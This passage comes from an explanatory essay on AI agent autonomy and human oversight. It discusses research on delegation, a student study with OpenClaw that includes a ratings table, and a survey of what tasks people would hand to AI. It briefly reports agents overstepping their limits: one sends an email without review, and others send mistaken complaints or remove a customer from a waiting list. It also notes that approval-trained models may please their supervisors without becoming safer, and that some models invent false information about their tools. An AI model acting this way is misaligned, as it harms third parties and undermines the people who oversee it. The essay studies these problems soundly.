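It is also unclear what counts as "fully autonomous". Coding agents write and run new code every day, which places them at the top level of the table. If the paper opposes all of them, that includes some of the most widely used agents, and it has to explain why their benefits don't count. Most supporters of early delegation could agree with the paper if it opposes only agents that can exceed the limits people set. The phrase "beyond predefined constraints" in its definition favours this narrower reading.

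Some companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence. The paper considers the objection that this technology would be fully autonomous and could help with problems such as climate change and hunger. The researchers answer that people should keep some control even then.

Two of them, Margaret Mitchell and Avijit Ghosh, returned to the subject in 2026 with Samir Passi, in the paper arguing that oversight degrades the overseer. They ask developers and employers to support the people who supervise agents, and no longer concentrate on forbidding a level of autonomy. This exposes a weakness in the earlier proposal, because a semi-autonomous agent is safer only if people still exercise the control it leaves them.

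They also reject the idea that better training will make oversight unnecessary. In the feedback loop they describe, training on users' approval could make a model better at pleasing its supervisors without making it safer.

### Whether adoption outruns people's ability to manage it

Mitchell and colleagues argue that waiting for people to adapt is not enough, because agents improve faster than researchers can learn how people supervise them, and some improvements create new problems. They cite research in which training models to reason better also made them invent more false information about their tools.

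Companies that favour wider use accept part of this. Anthropic cannot reliably link separate requests from its business customers into one agent's session, so it often cannot tell what an agent did from start to finish. It says methods for studying agents in real use are still at an early stage. The Decoder's *Microsoft CEO Nadella argues AI's real problem isn't capability* reports that Nadella wants systems that manage access rights and make tool use secure.

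The reply is that adoption is slower than the excitement suggests. In McKinsey's survey, the share of smaller organisations scaling agents did not grow in a year, so these organisations have time to prepare. Controls such as spending caps also work without new research on human attention.

The overhang and the management gap can exist together. Agents may be able to do more than firms allow, even though firms already allow more than they can supervise. Such a firm could gain more by improving its controls than by getting better agents.

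### Letting autonomy vary with the action

A middle view is that autonomy should depend on the stakes and on whether anyone can undo the action. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) tested how users feel about this by having twenty computer science students use OpenClaw for five tasks and rate each task on scales from 1 to 5.

| Task | Success | Trust in the agent | Wish for it to ask before acting |
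|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check which assignment file to submit | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

All 20 students objected that the agent sent the email without asking, though most thought the email was adequate or good. One had told the agent to send it but still expected a chance to review it first. Pochampally and colleagues call this reaction "delegation regret", meaning regret that the agent acted at all, even though it did the job well.

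The results suggest that students were bothered more by an action they could not undo and that another person would see than by high stakes alone. The assignment had the highest stakes, but the students did not much mind the agent checking it. This comparison is limited because the agent only identified the file and never submitted it. The email task also had the lowest rating for success, which may partly explain the low trust. The researchers acknowledge that the tasks differed in several ways at once, and 20 students from one university cannot represent users in general.

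The middle position is also practical. If only about eight in 1,000 actions are irreversible, a person could review those eight with some care. Anthropic opposes rules that require approval of every action, and focuses instead on whether people can monitor agents and step in. But stepping in after an email has been sent is too late, so irreversible actions need a limit or a check beforehand.

### What people want to keep for themselves

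Wheeler and colleagues asked 289 American adults about 45 tasks in nine areas of life. Each person rated one task per area, for a total of 2,601 answers. People favoured letting AI do the entire task in only 15 percent of answers, and giving it no part in 16 percent. The rest were in between.

People were most willing to delegate travel and communication. They wanted AI to handle communication tasks completely in 25.3 percent of answers. For mental health and emotional support, the figure was 10 percent, and almost a third wanted no AI at all. On average, they trusted a human worker, or a person working with an AI, more than an AI agent alone.

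People who trusted the agent more wanted to delegate more, as did those who expected to save money or had used AI for the task before. People who feared their lives would become less fulfilling wanted to delegate less. This effect was small, but it gives some support to Acemoglu's point about agency. Concern about privacy made no detectable difference after the researchers adjusted for the other factors.

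Wheeler and colleagues say people often want "bounded autonomy", in which AI does much of the work and a person keeps the final say. One participant wanted an agent to find appointment times but ask before booking. However, only 8.8 percent of the written answers explicitly asked for review, approval or similar control, while 66.2 percent asked for help or collaboration, which may not include a veto.

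Communication was among the most popular areas for delegation in the survey, yet Pochampally's students disliked an agent that sent an email. Both results can be right, because people may want an agent to do nearly all the work on a message and still want to press "send" themselves. The survey was also hypothetical, and its participants all had experience with AI, so people without that experience may be more cautious.

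Wheeler and colleagues cite a study of 844 tasks in 104 occupations, in which workers most often preferred an equal partnership with AI. For nearly half of the tasks, they wanted more human involvement than experts thought technically necessary. The experts judged only what the technology required. Workers may also care about their skills, their pay and whether they enjoy the job, so an employer could be wrong to see their preference as resistance to a useful tool.

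### Facts, values and other people's risk

Some of these disagreements are factual. Researchers could measure whether people get better at catching an agent's mistakes with practice, whether lessons from small tasks carry over to large ones, and whether bargaining agents cause more deals to fail. Someone who favours early delegation because they expect supervisors to improve should change their mind if supervisors do not.

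Other disagreements would remain even if agents made no mistakes. If a flawless agent took over all of a person's decisions about money, Acemoglu would still see a loss, while someone who hates managing money would see only a gain. People also differ in how much inequality they would accept for faster growth. A single rule for everyone would therefore override many people's preferences.

Delegating early can also put risks on people who do not share the benefits. Suppose a firm discovers a flaw in its agent after the agent has sent mistaken complaints to 20 suppliers. The firm learns from the mistake and keeps the labour savings, while the suppliers spend time answering the complaints. Even if early delegation does more good than harm overall, the suppliers could reasonably ask the firm to compensate them or to test its agent on internal records first. Likewise, a country that adopts agents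 quickly may grow faster, but the workers who lose their jobs may not share in the growth.

User surveys cannot settle this question, because they cover the people who would choose the agent but not the other people it would affect. The gym customer whom an AI assistant removed from a waiting list had not agreed to any risk, unlike someone who lets an agent sort their own inbox and so accepts a risk to their own messages.
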